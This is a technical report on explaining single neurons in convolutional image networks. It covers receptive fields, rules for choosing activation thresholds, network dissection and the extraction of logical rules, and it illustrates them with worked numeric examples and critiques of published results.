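# Explaining single neurons in convolutional networks: threshold conditions, average activation maps, network dissection and feature visualisation

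## What a neuron in a convolutional network is and what an explanation of it claims

A convolutional neural network is a program for processing images. It is a stack of layers, each of which computes a new set of grids of numbers from the grids below it. During training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights, the numbers that govern this computation, until the last layer gives the right label for most photographs in a large labelled collection. Nobody specifies what the layers in between should compute, yet researchers who inspected them found single components that respond to things with everyday names. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) cites examples from earlier work, including a component that detects table lamps in a network for classifying places and another that detects bicycle wheels in a network for classifying objects.

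"This neuron detects table lamps" is an explanation of a neuron. To judge it, a reader must know what number the neuron produces, which part of the picture that number depends on, and which pictures somebody looked at before making the claim.

### How a filter produces an activation map

A filter, or kernel, is a small grid of weights. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, describe convolution as a sliding operation: the filter moves across the input, and at each location every weight multiplies the input value beneath it, after which the products add up to one output number. Take an image of three by three brightness values and a filter of two by two weights:

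```
image        filter
1  6  2      -1  1
0  7  3      -1  1
1  5  5
```

The filter subtracts its left column from its right column, so the result is large where the image gets brighter from left to right. In the top left corner it covers 1, 6, 0 and 7, which gives −1 + 6 − 0 + 7 = 12. Layers usually add a constant, the bias, which training also sets. With a bias of −2, the result here is 10. One step to the right the filter covers 6, 2, 7 and 3, which gives −6 + 2 − 7 + 3 = −8, or −10 with the bias. The two lower placements give 9 and −6.

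The last step is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. What remains is the activation map of this filter for this image:

```
10  0
 9  0
```

The ReLU turns both −10 and −6 into zero, but the difference between negative values is sometimes meaningful. *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter, shows a channel whose value before the ReLU is highest for wheels and lowest for something that seems to have eyes. Researchers should therefore state whether they recorded activations before or after the ReLU.

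The map is smaller than the image because a filter of width 2 fits into a row of three pixels in only two places. These losses add up over many layers. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives the example of ten layers of 5 × 5 filters, which would reduce an image of 240 × 240 pixels to 200 × 200, removing about 30 per cent of its area. Designers prevent this by padding the edges with zeros. Where they want smaller maps, they increase the stride, which is the number of pixels the filter moves at each step, or insert pooling layers, which keep only the maximum or the average of each small window. For an input of width i, a filter of width k, padding p on each side and stride s, Dumoulin and Visin give the output width as (i + 2p − k)/s, rounded down, plus 1. A pooling window of width 3 with stride 2 and no padding thus reduces a map 55 values wide to one of (55 − 3)/2 + 1 = 27.

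Real filters also have depth. A colour photograph consists of three grids, for red, green and blue, so a 5 × 5 filter in the first layer has 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 weights. If that layer has 96 filters, it produces 96 activation maps, and a filter in the next layer can have 96 slices, one for each map. The network sums the results from these slices, then adds the bias and applies the ReLU. Deeper neurons therefore respond to combinations of patterns from the layer below.

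### One channel, many positions

Researchers use the word "neuron" in two ways, as *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) points out. Some mean a filter together with its whole map. Others call that a channel and use "neuron" for a single position in the map. The two meanings give very different counts. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reports that its network, now known as AlexNet, has 500,000 neurons, which makes sense only if every position counts separately. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) lists 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 channels for AlexNet's five convolutional layers, a total of 1,376.

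In this report, a neuron is a whole channel, and one explanation covers all its positions. The positions share the same weights, so a pattern that raises the value at one position raises the value at any other if it appears there instead, with a partial exception at the padded borders.

Most of the evidence about such neurons comes from a few networks. AlexNet, with five convolutional layers, is the oldest and shallowest. VGG-16 has sixteen layers with weights, thirteen of them convolutional, and uses 3 × 3 filters throughout. GoogLeNet, also known as Inception V1, applies filters of several sizes side by side, and *Learned Features* reports that it has more than 5,000 channels. ResNet-50 is a fifty-layer residual network, in which skip connections add the input of a group of layers to the group's output.

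Two datasets also recur. The version of ImageNet commonly used for training has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, mostly of objects. Places365 contains scenes such as kitchens and coasts, and its standard version has 1,803,460 training images in 365 categories (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2016, *Places*). AlexNet has the same layers whether it is trained on ImageNet or Places365, but its neurons learn different weights, so a claim about "neuron 13" is meaningless without the network, the layer and the training data.

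### The part of the image behind each value

Each value in an activation map depends on a limited part of the image, its receptive field. In the worked example this is a square of 2 × 2 pixels. A second layer with a 2 × 2 filter would combine four neighbouring values of the first map, which together depend on 3 × 3 pixels. Strides and pooling make the receptive field grow much faster. In AlexNet, neighbouring positions in the third convolutional layer are 16 pixels apart in the image, so the next 3 × 3 filter widens the receptive field by 2 × 16 = 32 pixels. This matches the widths that Zhou and colleagues give, 99 pixels for the third layer and 131 for the fourth. After the final pooling layer the width is 195 pixels.

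These figures show which pixels can affect a value, but not how much each one does. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) shows that pixels near the centre have far more influence than those at the edge, because they reach the output by more paths. For a single row of pixels under four layers of width-2 filters with all weights equal to 1, the receptive field is five pixels wide and the numbers of paths are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. With more layers, the profile approaches a bell curve. Its width grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the receptive field grows in proportion to the number of layers, so the influential part is a shrinking share of the whole. The derivation leaves out the ReLU and assumes similar weights in every layer, but simulations with random weights and ReLUs gave nearly the same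 shape.

Measurements on trained networks agree. Zhou and colleagues took the images that activated a neuron most, made about 5,000 copies of each, and covered a different patch of 11 × 11 pixels in every copy. They mapped how much covering each patch changed the activation, with a large change meaning that the patch mattered. They then centred the maps on the position of the highest activation and averaged them. For neurons after AlexNet's last pooling layer, the part that mattered was on average 72 pixels wide in the network trained on scenes and 70 in the one trained on ImageNet. The theoretical receptive field is 195 pixels wide, so the part that mattered covered only about 14 per cent of its area. Most of a crop showing a deep neuron's full receptive field therefore hardly affected the neuron.

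The term "effective receptive field" is used in two ways. Luo and colleagues use it for the influential central part of the image area that can affect a neuron. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) uses it for that entire area, and uses "receptive field" for the region of the previous layer to which the neuron connects.

### From one map to a record of responses

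To see where in a photograph a neuron was active, researchers enlarge its map to the size of the photograph. Bau and colleagues place each value at the centre of its receptive field and fill the gaps by bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four nearest values. In the worked example, the point midway between all four positions would get (10 + 0 + 9 + 0)/4 = 4.75. Enlargement adds no information. The map of a neuron in AlexNet's last convolutional layer has only 13 × 13 = 169 values, so if the enlarged map seems to trace the outline of a lamp, the outline's smoothness comes from the interpolation. A bright area also doesn't mark exactly the pixels that produced the activation, because each value depends on a whole receptive field around its centre.

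Many methods need a single number for each image instead of a grid. This summary activation is usually the maximum of the map, its mean, or its norm (the square root of the sum of the squared values), and the choice can change which images rank highest. The map above, with values 10, 0, 9 and 0, has a maximum of 10, a mean of 4.75 and a norm of about 13.5. A second image that gives 6 at all four positions has a maximum of 6, a mean of 6 and a norm of 12. The first image ranks higher by the maximum and the norm, but the second ranks higher by the mean. This is because the maximum favours images in which the pattern occurs strongly somewhere, even in a small area, while the mean favours images that the pattern fills.

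The probing dataset is the set of images on which researchers record a neuron's activations. It need not be the training data, and it limits what an explanation can contain. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that, with their own labelled dataset, a neuron that matches a concept missing from the labels will score badly however clear its behaviour is. The mix of images matters too. Zhou and colleagues ran about 200,000 images, half of objects and half of scenes, through two versions of AlexNet, one trained on ImageNet and the other on scenes. For each version, they picked the 100 images with the highest average activation in a late layer. Object photographs from ImageNet made up 78 per cent of these images for the version trained on ImageNet and 24 per cent for the version trained on scenes. A probing dataset of scenes alone would have left out most of the images that most strongly activated the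 ImageNet version.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) cites work on the language model BERT in which neurons that appeared to have a clear meaning on one probing dataset seemed to do something completely different on another. The paper attributes this partly to the habit of looking only at the inputs with the highest activations, which is just as common with images.

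### What an explanation claims

A neuron is a function that takes an image and returns an activation. Oikarinen and colleagues define the goal of an explanation as an approximation of this function that people can understand. Anyone with the weights can compute the function exactly, but the millions of multiplications involved are of no use to a reader. An explanation such as "table lamps" is useful if it predicts the activations reasonably well.

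On this definition, the claim is that the neuron is active where there are table lamps and inactive where there are none. A set of strongly activating images that all contain lamps doesn't fully support either part of this claim, because the neuron may ignore most other lamps and may also respond moderately to umbrellas. An explanation can also be about whole images ("active when the picture contains a lamp") or about positions ("active where the lamp is"), and evidence for the first does not establish the second.

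Oikarinen and colleagues split the network in two at the neuron's layer. The lower part turns the image into activations, and an input-based explanation approximates that part for one neuron. The upper part turns the whole layer's activations into the network's output, and an output-based explanation describes how the output changes when one neuron's activation changes while the others stay fixed. The two kinds of explanation require different experiments. *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, a survey by Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), makes the same distinction between studies that alter the input and measure the neuron and studies that alter the neuron and measure the output.

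One neuron in a VGG-16 trained to classify scenes illustrates both input-based and output-based explanations. Researchers labelled it "snow" by comparing the places where it was active with the places where a separate segmentation model found snow, which is input-based evidence. Feucht and Bau report that when the researchers set its activation to zero, accuracy on the class "ski resort" fell by 9 to 10 per cent, which is output-based evidence. Neither result implies the other. A perfect snow detector would have almost no effect on the output if the later layers gave it weights near zero, and a neuron that matters for ski resorts might respond to chairlifts instead of snow. Oikarinen and colleagues consider both kinds of explanation equally important, but most published work is input-based, and "this neuron detects table lamps" is most plainly read as an input-based claim.

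A heat map, or saliency map, marks the pixels of one image that mattered most for one prediction. Lee and colleagues note that almost all earlier surveys of explainable AI deal mainly with heat maps. A heat map for a photograph classified as "bedroom" may highlight the bed, but it does not explain any particular neuron or the classification of any other photograph. An enlarged activation map laid over a photograph looks just like a heat map, so the two are easy to confuse. The activation map shows where one neuron was active, whether or not the prediction depended on that activity.

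To explain a neuron, researchers first run the probing dataset through the network and record the activation maps. They then set a threshold above which the neuron counts as active, since a phrase such as "responds to lamps" has no definite meaning without one. Next they produce a description, which may be a rule, an average map, a label, a generated image or a sentence. Finally, they score how well the description predicts the activations. Oikarinen and colleagues insist on doing this with images that were not used to produce the description.

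## Choosing the threshold above which a neuron counts as active

An activation map holds numbers, while an explanation such as "responds to dogs" is either true or false of a picture. A threshold condition, "the neuron's activation is above T", connects the two. Once a researcher has fixed T, every image, or every position in it, either meets the condition or fails it. Binarisation replaces each activation that meets the condition with 1 and every other with 0. Oikarinen and colleagues define it as a function from the whole list of a neuron's activations to an equally long list of ones and zeros. It needs the whole list because, under several common rules, whether one image counts as active depends on the other images.

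A single T would not work for all neurons because their activations differ in scale. In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) labelled the neurons of one layer and tested each on web images that matched its label. The median activation was 8.08 for neuron 43 and 1.44 for neuron 18. With a common threshold of 5, neuron 43 would be active on most of its images and neuron 18 on fewer than half of its images. Most rules therefore compute a separate T for each neuron.

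### One position or a whole image

The neuron's activation at position p of image x is a(x, p). The neuron counts as active at that position if a(x, p) > T, where T is the threshold. For a whole image, the activation map must first be reduced to a single number, the summary activation s(x), and the neuron counts as active if s(x) > T.

If s is the maximum, it is above T exactly when the activation at one or more positions is above T, so "active on this image" means "active somewhere in this image". This equivalence does not hold for the mean or the norm. A high mean may come from a small area of strong activation or a large area of moderate activation.

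This difference can change which image counts as active. One map from the previous section has the values 10, 0, 9 and 0, and the other has 6 everywhere. If T is halfway between their summary activations, only the first image is active under the maximum or the l2 norm used there. Under the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute values, the summaries are 19 and 24, so T is 21.5 and only the second image is active.

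Pooling can also reverse the l1 result. If a pooling layer keeps only the maximum of each map, the l1 norms become 10 and 6. Only the threshold T = 0 avoids this problem, because after a ReLU the maximum, the mean and both norms are positive for exactly the same images.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) used both kinds of condition for one neuron, which they labelled "airplane", in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on Places365. To mark where in a picture the neuron was active, they used the level that its activation exceeds at 1 per cent of positions. To decide whether a whole ImageNet photograph showed an aeroplane, they required a peak activation above 23.4. This second condition had a balanced accuracy of 85.6 per cent, which is the average of the share of aeroplane photographs on which the neuron was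 active and the share of other photographs on which it was not. This accuracy does not measure how closely the marked areas follow the outlines of aeroplanes.

### Ten images under six rules

An invented example makes the rules easier to compare. A neuron has the following peak activations on ten images:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
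| Peak activation | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Content | – | – | – | – | cat | dog | dog | cat | dog | dog |

The common rules give these active sets:

| Rule | T | Active images | Dogs among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above zero | 0 | 3 to 10 (eight) | 4 |
| Best split for "dog" | 1.15 | 6 to 10 (five) | 4 |
| Above the mean | 1.89 | 7 to 10 (four) | 3 |
| Above half the maximum | 3.0 | 8 to 10 (three) | 2 |
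| Top 20 per cent | from 3.1 to just below 4.8 | 9 and 10 (two) | 2 |
| At least 80 per cent of the maximum | 4.8 | 9 and 10 (two) | 2 |

The activations are the same in every row. If the top 20 per cent count as active, the neuron is active only on dogs, but if all those above zero count, half of the images it is active on show dogs.

### Above zero

The argument for T = 0 is that the ReLU already sets negative values to zero, and where a neuron's output is zero, it contributes nothing to the sums in the next layer. This threshold also needs no probing dataset, because whether an image activates the neuron depends on that image alone.

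The drawback is that weak activations count as much as strong ones. In the example, the neuron counts as active on both image 3, with a value of 0.2, and image 10, with a value of 6.0. In a convolutional layer, the rule becomes very permissive for whole images because a slightly positive value at any one position is enough for the neuron to count as active on the image. A neuron in AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 169 positions.

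### A fraction of the maximum

One rule sets the threshold T to c × M, where M is the neuron's largest summary activation on the probing dataset and c is a fraction such as 0.5 or 0.8. This adjusts the threshold to each neuron's scale and selects only strong responses.

Dalal and colleagues set two cut-offs as percentages of M. They ran 1,370 photographs of scenes through ResNet50V2, a residual network, and recorded the 64 neurons of a dense layer. Each neuron in such a layer gives one number per image, so no summary is necessary. Images that reached at least 80 per cent of M formed the positive set, and images at or below 20 per cent formed the negative set. For neuron 1, M was 10.90, so the cut-offs were 8.72 and 2.18. A logic-based program then searched for a label that separated the two sets. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods for Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis* (Dalal,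 Rayan and colleagues, 2024) kept both cut-offs, and *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2026) applied them to another network and dataset.

Two cut-offs keep doubtful images out of both sets, which makes a label easier to find but also removes evidence. In the example, 20 per cent of the maximum is 1.2, so images 1 to 5 are negative, images 9 and 10 are positive, and images 6, 7 and 8 are excluded. The excluded images are two of the four dogs and the cat with the peak of 3.1, the only image that would count against the label "dog".

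The main weakness of the rule is that M comes from a single image. Suppose image 10 had given 12 instead of 6. Half the maximum would then be 6, and the neuron would no longer count as active on images 8 and 9, although its activations on them had not changed. One odd photograph in the probing dataset can do this to any neuron, and a larger dataset is more likely to contain one. An easy check is to remove the image with the highest activation and see how many others change status.

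The choice of c has little justification. The 2023 paper describes 80 per cent as ad hoc, and the 2024 paper calls it "somewhat arbitrary". An appendix to the 2023 paper compares four ways of forming the positive and negative sets, with positive images defined as those above zero, those at 50 per cent of the maximum or more, or those at 80 per cent or more. For each version, the paper reports how often images found with the resulting labels activated the neuron, and it concludes that the differences were small. This is weak evidence because the network was incompletely trained and classified badly, as the paper warns, and many neurons scored close to 0 or 100 per cent in every version. Among the others, neuron 14 ranged from 38.70 to 50.48 per cent and neuron 22 from 26.00 to 37.32.

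### The mean over the training data

Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020), in *ERIC*, needed to turn every neuron in several layers into a true-or-false variable, so that they could write logical rules connecting one layer to the next. Their T is the neuron's average norm over the n training images:

T = (‖A₁‖ + ‖A₂‖ + … + ‖Aₙ‖) / n

Here Aᵢ is the activation map for image i, taken after pooling if a pooling layer follows the convolution. Image i gets the value 1 if the norm of Aᵢ exceeds T and −1 otherwise, which carries the same information as 1 and 0.

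In preliminary experiments, the l1 norm gave higher fidelity than the l2 norm, meaning that the extracted rules agreed more often with the network's own classifications. This is a good reason to prefer the l1 norm for imitating the network, but it is not evidence that the resulting condition matches anything a person would recognise. The l1 norm also favours images in which a pattern covers a large area.

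The mean uses every image, so it is steadier than a fraction of the maximum, but extreme values still affect it. If image 10 had a peak of 12, the mean of the peaks would rise from 1.89 to 2.49 and image 7 would no longer count as active. What "above the mean" tells us also depends on how a neuron's activations are distributed. If a neuron gives 10 on one image in a hundred and 0 on the rest, its mean is 0.1 and the rule separates the rare strong responses perfectly. But if its summary activation always lies between 100 and 102, with a mean near 101, it may count as active on half the images because of a difference of only 1 or 2 per cent. The mean also depends on the mix of training images, since adding many that leave the neuron silent lowers T for all the others.

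### A top quantile

Network dissection, a method for matching neurons to labelled concepts, fixes how often a neuron is active. Bau and colleagues chose each neuron's T so that

P(a(x, p) > T) = 0.005

where the probability covers every position of every image in the probing dataset. The neuron is thus active at 0.5 per cent of positions. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended account of the method, kept this value. The 2020 paper by Bau and colleagues uses 1 per cent, which doubles the active area, so results from the two versions are not directly comparable.

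The advantage is that the rule doesn't depend on the scale of a neuron's activations. Multiplying them all by ten changes T but not the active positions. The size of extreme values doesn't matter either. If the peak in image 10 were 12 instead of 6, the top 20 per cent would still be images 9 and 10. This makes the rule suitable for comparing thousands of neurons, or neurons from different networks.

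The drawback is that every neuron is then active equally often, whatever it does. Even if the ten peaks ran from 0.01 to 0.10, the rule would still select two images. The rule also limits how much of a common concept a neuron can cover. The example contains four dogs, so even a perfect dog detector would be active on only half of them. Likewise, if sky fills 5 per cent of all positions, a neuron that is active at 0.5 per cent of positions can cover at most a tenth of the sky. The quantile therefore influences which label fits best. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) found, for 100 randomly chosen neurons, that lower thresholds favour colours and higher ones favour objects.

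When the top 0.5 per cent of positions count as active, the share of images containing an active position can still differ widely between neurons. With maps of 169 positions, it could be as low as 0.5 per cent, if the active positions fill every map they occur in, or as high as 0.5 × 169 = 84.5 per cent, if no image has more than one. Most images may therefore contain an active position for some neurons.

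Bau and colleagues computed T from the original small maps but applied it after enlarging them to the size of the photograph. This can change the result, because interpolation lowers isolated peaks. Between a position with value 10 and a neighbour with value 0, for example, the enlarged map falls in a straight line, so only the first fifth of the distance stays above a threshold of 8. The share of active pixels may therefore differ from 0.5 per cent. The 2020 paper works with positions in the enlarged map throughout.

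Second, the 2017 definition of T uses "greater than", while the binarisation uses "greater than or equal to". The difference matters only when many activations are equal, and after a ReLU many are zero. If a neuron is positive at only 0.3 per cent of positions, an ordinary quantile function returns T = 0, and the binarisation then selects every position in the dataset instead of just those 0.3 per cent. Neurons that are almost always zero therefore need separate treatment.

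### The split with the highest information gain

The rules so far use only the neuron's activations. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2020) also uses the network's predictions. Its rule is to choose the T that is most informative about the network's predicted label, measured by information gain.

The calculation starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty about a label. If the possible labels have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

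H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

in bits. It is 0 when all images have the same label and 1 when two labels are equally common. The information gain of a threshold is the entropy of all the images minus the average entropy of the two groups that the threshold creates, weighted by their size.

If the network labels every picture in the example correctly, it labels four of the ten as dogs, and the entropy of "dog or not" is about 0.97 bits. A threshold of 1.15, midway between 0.9 and 1.4, splits the images into two groups of five. The lower group contains no dogs and has entropy 0. The upper group contains four dogs and a cat and has entropy 0.72. The weighted average is 0.36, so the gain is 0.97 − 0.36 = 0.61 bits. No other threshold does better. A threshold between 3.1 and 4.8, for instance, gives an upper group of two dogs but leaves the other two dogs among the eight images below it,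 so the gain is only 0.32 bits.

Like a quantile, this rule depends on the order of the images and not on the size of the largest value, but it lets the number of active images vary from neuron to neuron. It also builds the label into the condition, so the best threshold can change even though the neuron doesn't. For "cat or not", the best threshold for the same neuron is 0.7, with a gain of 0.17 bits. Odense and d'Avila Garcez use all the output labels together, and for "dog", "cat" and "neither" the best threshold is again 0.7, with a gain of 0.97 bits. If somebody picks 1.15 because it separates dogs, and then reports that the neuron is active on all four dogs and only one other image, that result is partly due to the search for T. It needs to be tested on new images with T held fixed.

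For convolutional layers, the method narrows the condition further. Each position in a map has its own best threshold, and the method keeps only the position with the highest gain. In the paper's example, a network for small pictures of clothing, each first-layer map has 28 × 28 = 784 positions. The method selected position 96, which corresponds to a patch centred at row 3, column 12, with a threshold of 0.0004. The paper calls this position "neuron 96", but it is one position of one channel, and the condition ignores the channel's other 783 positions.

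Its gain was 0.015, which is less than 1 per cent of the uncertainty about the label if the ten kinds of clothing are equally common. An early neuron that responds to a simple pattern near the top edge is almost no help in predicting the final class, so the gain gives little basis for choosing a threshold, and the chosen one is practically zero. The method then sets thresholds for the neurons in the layer below by how well each threshold predicts whether this first condition holds. A neuron that feeds into several others can therefore have several thresholds, one for each neuron it helps to explain.

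### What to record

Unclear thresholds have already led to figures that cannot both be right. Dalal and colleagues collected 47 new web images of crosswalks for neuron 1, whose 80 per cent cut-off is 8.72. They reported that 43 of the images (91.49 per cent) reached the cut-off, but also that the median activation on these images was 4.13. If more than half the images had reached 8.72, the median would be at least 8.72.

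Judging by their other results, they probably used T = 0 for these percentages, counting every image with an activation above zero. For each of 20 neurons, they list the share of unrelated images that activated it and the median activation on those images. The median is zero whenever the share is below half and positive whenever it is above half, which is exactly the pattern that T = 0 would produce. The 32 neurons that Sen Sarma and colleagues tested show the same pattern. Dalal and colleagues repeat the 91.49 per cent in their 2024 paper but say only that the images "activate" the neuron.

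The threshold affects how strongly the results support a neuron's label. Neuron 43, labelled "central reservation", was active on 97.50 per cent of the images for that label and 85.42 per cent of unrelated images. The first figure would be impressive if "active" meant above 80 per cent of the maximum, but both are unremarkable if it meant above zero.

Someone who wants to repeat a binarisation needs to know:

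- the network, layer and neuron, and whether the activations come from before or after the ReLU and any pooling;
- whether the condition applies to positions or to whole images, and which summary activation it uses for images;
- the rule, the value of T for each neuron, and whether an activation equal to T counts as active;
- which images, and which labels if any, went into computing T;
- whether enlargement of the maps came before or after the computation of T and the binarisation;
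- what happened to images between two cut-offs;
- on how many images or positions each neuron was active;
- whether T stayed fixed when new images came in.

The last point is easy to overlook with quantiles. Suppose a researcher sets T to 4 from the ten images above and then shows the neuron ten photographs of cars, none of which produces a peak above 0.5. The neuron counts as active on none of them if T stays at 4, but on two if the researcher recomputes the top 20 per cent from the car photographs.

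## Writing rules for when a neuron is active

A threshold condition is true or false of each image, so it can take part in a logical rule. Let X₁ stand for "neuron 1 is above its threshold". X₁ and its negation ¬X₁ ("neuron 1 is not above its threshold") are literals, the smallest parts of a rule. The rule

H ← X₁ ∧ ¬X₂

reads "H holds if X₁ holds and X₂ does not". H is the condition that the rule explains, for example that a certain neuron in the fourth layer is active, while X₁ and X₂ are conditions on neurons in the third layer. If several rules have the same left side, any one of them is enough.

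Rules for neighbouring layers form a chain. The first set derives the output class from conditions on the last hidden layer, the next set derives those conditions from the layer below, and so on down to the pixels. Researchers judge the rules by their fidelity, which is how well they agree with the network, and by their size, because a rule with thousands of conditions is too long for people to follow.

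### A neuron as a "2 of 3" rule

Take a neuron with three inputs, each with weight 1, and a bias of −1.5. If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, two ones give 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and a single one gives −0.5. The neuron is therefore active exactly when at least two inputs are 1:

H ← 2-of-{X₁, X₂, X₃}

This is an M-of-N rule, meaning that at least M of its N conditions must hold. It is shorthand for three ordinary rules with the bodies X₁ ∧ X₂, X₁ ∧ X₃ and X₂ ∧ X₃.

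In most networks, however, inputs are not limited to 0 and 1, so the rule can be wrong. Suppose each literal means "this input is above 0.3" and the inputs are 0.9, 0.4 and 0. Two literals are true, so the rule predicts that the neuron is active. But the neuron computes 0.9 + 0.4 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.2, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the neuron is inactive.

No threshold shared by all the inputs makes the rule exact. For any threshold below 0.75, two inputs just above it and a third at 0 satisfy the rule but add up to less than 1.5. With a threshold of 0.75 or more, three inputs of 0.7 make every literal false, although their sum of 2.1 activates the neuron. The rule's accuracy therefore depends on how often such combinations occur in practice.

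### Decision trees from the output to the input

Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen (2016), in *DeepRED*, built a full chain of rules out of decision trees. A decision tree asks one question at a time, such as "is h₂ above 0.5?", and each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. Every path from the first question to a verdict is a rule. DeepRED proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with the rule "if the output neuron for class v is above 0.5, the class is v".
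2. It runs the training examples through the network and records all activations. C4.5, a standard program for learning decision trees, then predicts the output condition from the last hidden layer, choosing both the neurons and their thresholds.
3. For each condition in the resulting rules, it learns another tree that predicts this condition from the layer below, and it repeats this down to the inputs.
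4. It merges the rules by replacing every hidden condition with the rules for that condition. On the way it deletes impossible combinations, such as "i₁ < 0.1 and i₁ > 0.2", and redundant conditions.

In the paper's illustration, the top tree gives the rule "if h₂ > 0.5 and h₁ ≤ 0.6, then class 1". A lower tree has three rules for h₂ > 0.5. If there were also two rules for h₁ ≤ 0.6, merging would give up to 3 × 2 = 6 rules for class 1.

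This multiplication is the main obstacle to chaining. Suppose a neuron follows a 2-of-3 rule over three neurons, each of which follows a 2-of-3 rule over three others, and so on. Writing this out as ordinary rules takes 3 rules of two conditions for one layer, 27 rules of four conditions for two layers, and 2,187 rules of eight conditions for three layers.

Zilke and colleagues tested DeepRED on five fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives all the values of the layer below, rather than on convolutional networks. Of 141 runs, 46 per cent exceeded the limit of 10,000 megabytes of memory or 24 hours. The largest input came from MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. A network with hidden layers of ten and five neurons separated the digit 1 from the rest. Of 21 runs on this network, 4 succeeded, and only because a preliminary step had removed pixels the network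 did not need.

DeepRED's clearest success was on a network that computes parity, reporting whether the number of ones among eight inputs is odd. Given 150 of the 256 possible inputs, DeepRED produced rules that agreed with the network on all 256, while C4.5, trained only on the network's inputs and answers, never beat chance on new inputs. The perfect rule set has 128 rules with eight conditions each, one rule for every input with the answer "odd", so a reader would hardly discover parity from it. On an artificial problem that suits decision trees, C4.5 alone gave shorter and more faithful rules than DeepRED.

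### One M-of-N rule for each activation map

Odense and d'Avila Garcez explain each layer separately and put a price on complexity. The thresholds for the target neuron and its inputs come from information gain, as in the previous section, and each activation map gets a single rule, for its most informative position. The search for that rule has three steps:

1. Negate the literals of inputs with negative weights, because those inputs work against the target.
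2. Sort the literals by the size of their weights, ignoring the sign.
3. For every N, take the first N literals and try every M. Keep the rule with the lowest loss.

The loss of a rule R is

L(R) = E(R) + β C(R)

where E(R) is the share of test examples on which the rule and the neuron disagree, C(R) measures complexity, and β sets how much complexity costs. To compute C, they count the literals in the written-out rule, which is M times the number of ways of choosing M conditions from N. They take the logarithm and divide it by the logarithm of the largest count possible for that number of inputs. The 2-of-3 rule has 2 × 3 = 6 literals. For a neuron with three inputs no rule is longer, so C is 1. For a neuron with 25 inputs, such as a 5 × 5 filter on a grey image, the longest rule has about 67.6 million literals and the same 2-of-3 rule has a complexity of only 0.10.

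For a first-layer neuron in the paper's network for pictures of clothing, the search gave a 5-of-13 rule, then a 3-of-4 rule under a mild penalty and a single condition under a heavy one. The paper lists the errors as 0.025, 0.043 and 0.13 per cent, but these are probably fractions, which would make the errors 2.5, 4.3 and 13 per cent. The paper also lists an error of 0.013 per cent for a layer whose rules, at a similar complexity, are 98.7 per cent accurate in its results table, which implies an error of 1.3 per cent.

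The complexity measure overstates how difficult such rules are. The 5-of-13 rule expands to 1,287 ordinary rules, yet "at least 5 of these 13 pixel conditions hold" is not hard to understand.

Sorting the inputs by weight reduces the number of rules to check from exponential in the number of inputs to roughly the square of that number. The search is guaranteed to find the best M-of-N rule if the inputs can take every combination of values, but this guarantee doesn't hold for images because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Odense and d'Avila Garcez therefore compared their search with CORELS, a program that finds optimal rule lists, on small fully connected networks. When CORELS finished, M-of-N rules of similar complexity were at most about three percentage points less accurate.

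### From convolutional neurons to the class

ERIC, Townsend and colleagues' method, treats each convolutional neuron as one literal for the whole image. Its trees resemble DeepRED's, with a limit on depth and no further branching when a branch would cover too few images. It writes rules only for when a statement is true and assumes the statement is false otherwise. If A and B together imply C, and A without B also implies C, it merges the two rules into "A implies C".

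Townsend and colleagues trained VGG-16 networks on every combination of three of the five kinds of road scene in Places365. The programs whose rules went straight from the thirteenth convolutional layer to the class had 25 to 36 rules and 127 to 197 conditions. The best program was 90.3 per cent accurate on test images of desert roads, forest roads and streets, compared with 94.7 per cent for the network. The largest drop in accuracy was for driveways, forest roads and streets, from 90.9 per cent for the network to 69.6 per cent for the program. The paper shows fidelity only in graphs.

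Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, also start from the last convolutional layer, but they replace the trees with rules that have exceptions. The standard illustration is "X flies if X is a bird and X is not a penguin". The learning program first collects conditions that cover many images of a class and few others. If the rule still covers images of other classes, the program swaps the roles of the two groups and learns a rule for the exception in the same way. A result may look like this:

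class 2 ← ¬X₃ ∧ X₅₄ ∧ ¬exception₁

A separate rule defines exception₁ using additional neurons. The program tests the rules from the top, and the first one that applies determines the class.

These figures come from Padalkar and colleagues. Fidelity and accuracy are percentages, and size is the total number of conditions in the rules.

| Classes | Network accuracy | ERIC: fidelity, accuracy, size | NeSyFOLD: fidelity, accuracy, size |
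|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 97 | 89, 89, 52 | 93, 92, 28 |
| 3 kinds of room | 94 | 82, 81, 118 | 85, 84, 49 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 96 | –, 90, 127 | 94, 92, 26 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 89 | –, 75, 176 | 83, 79, 60 |
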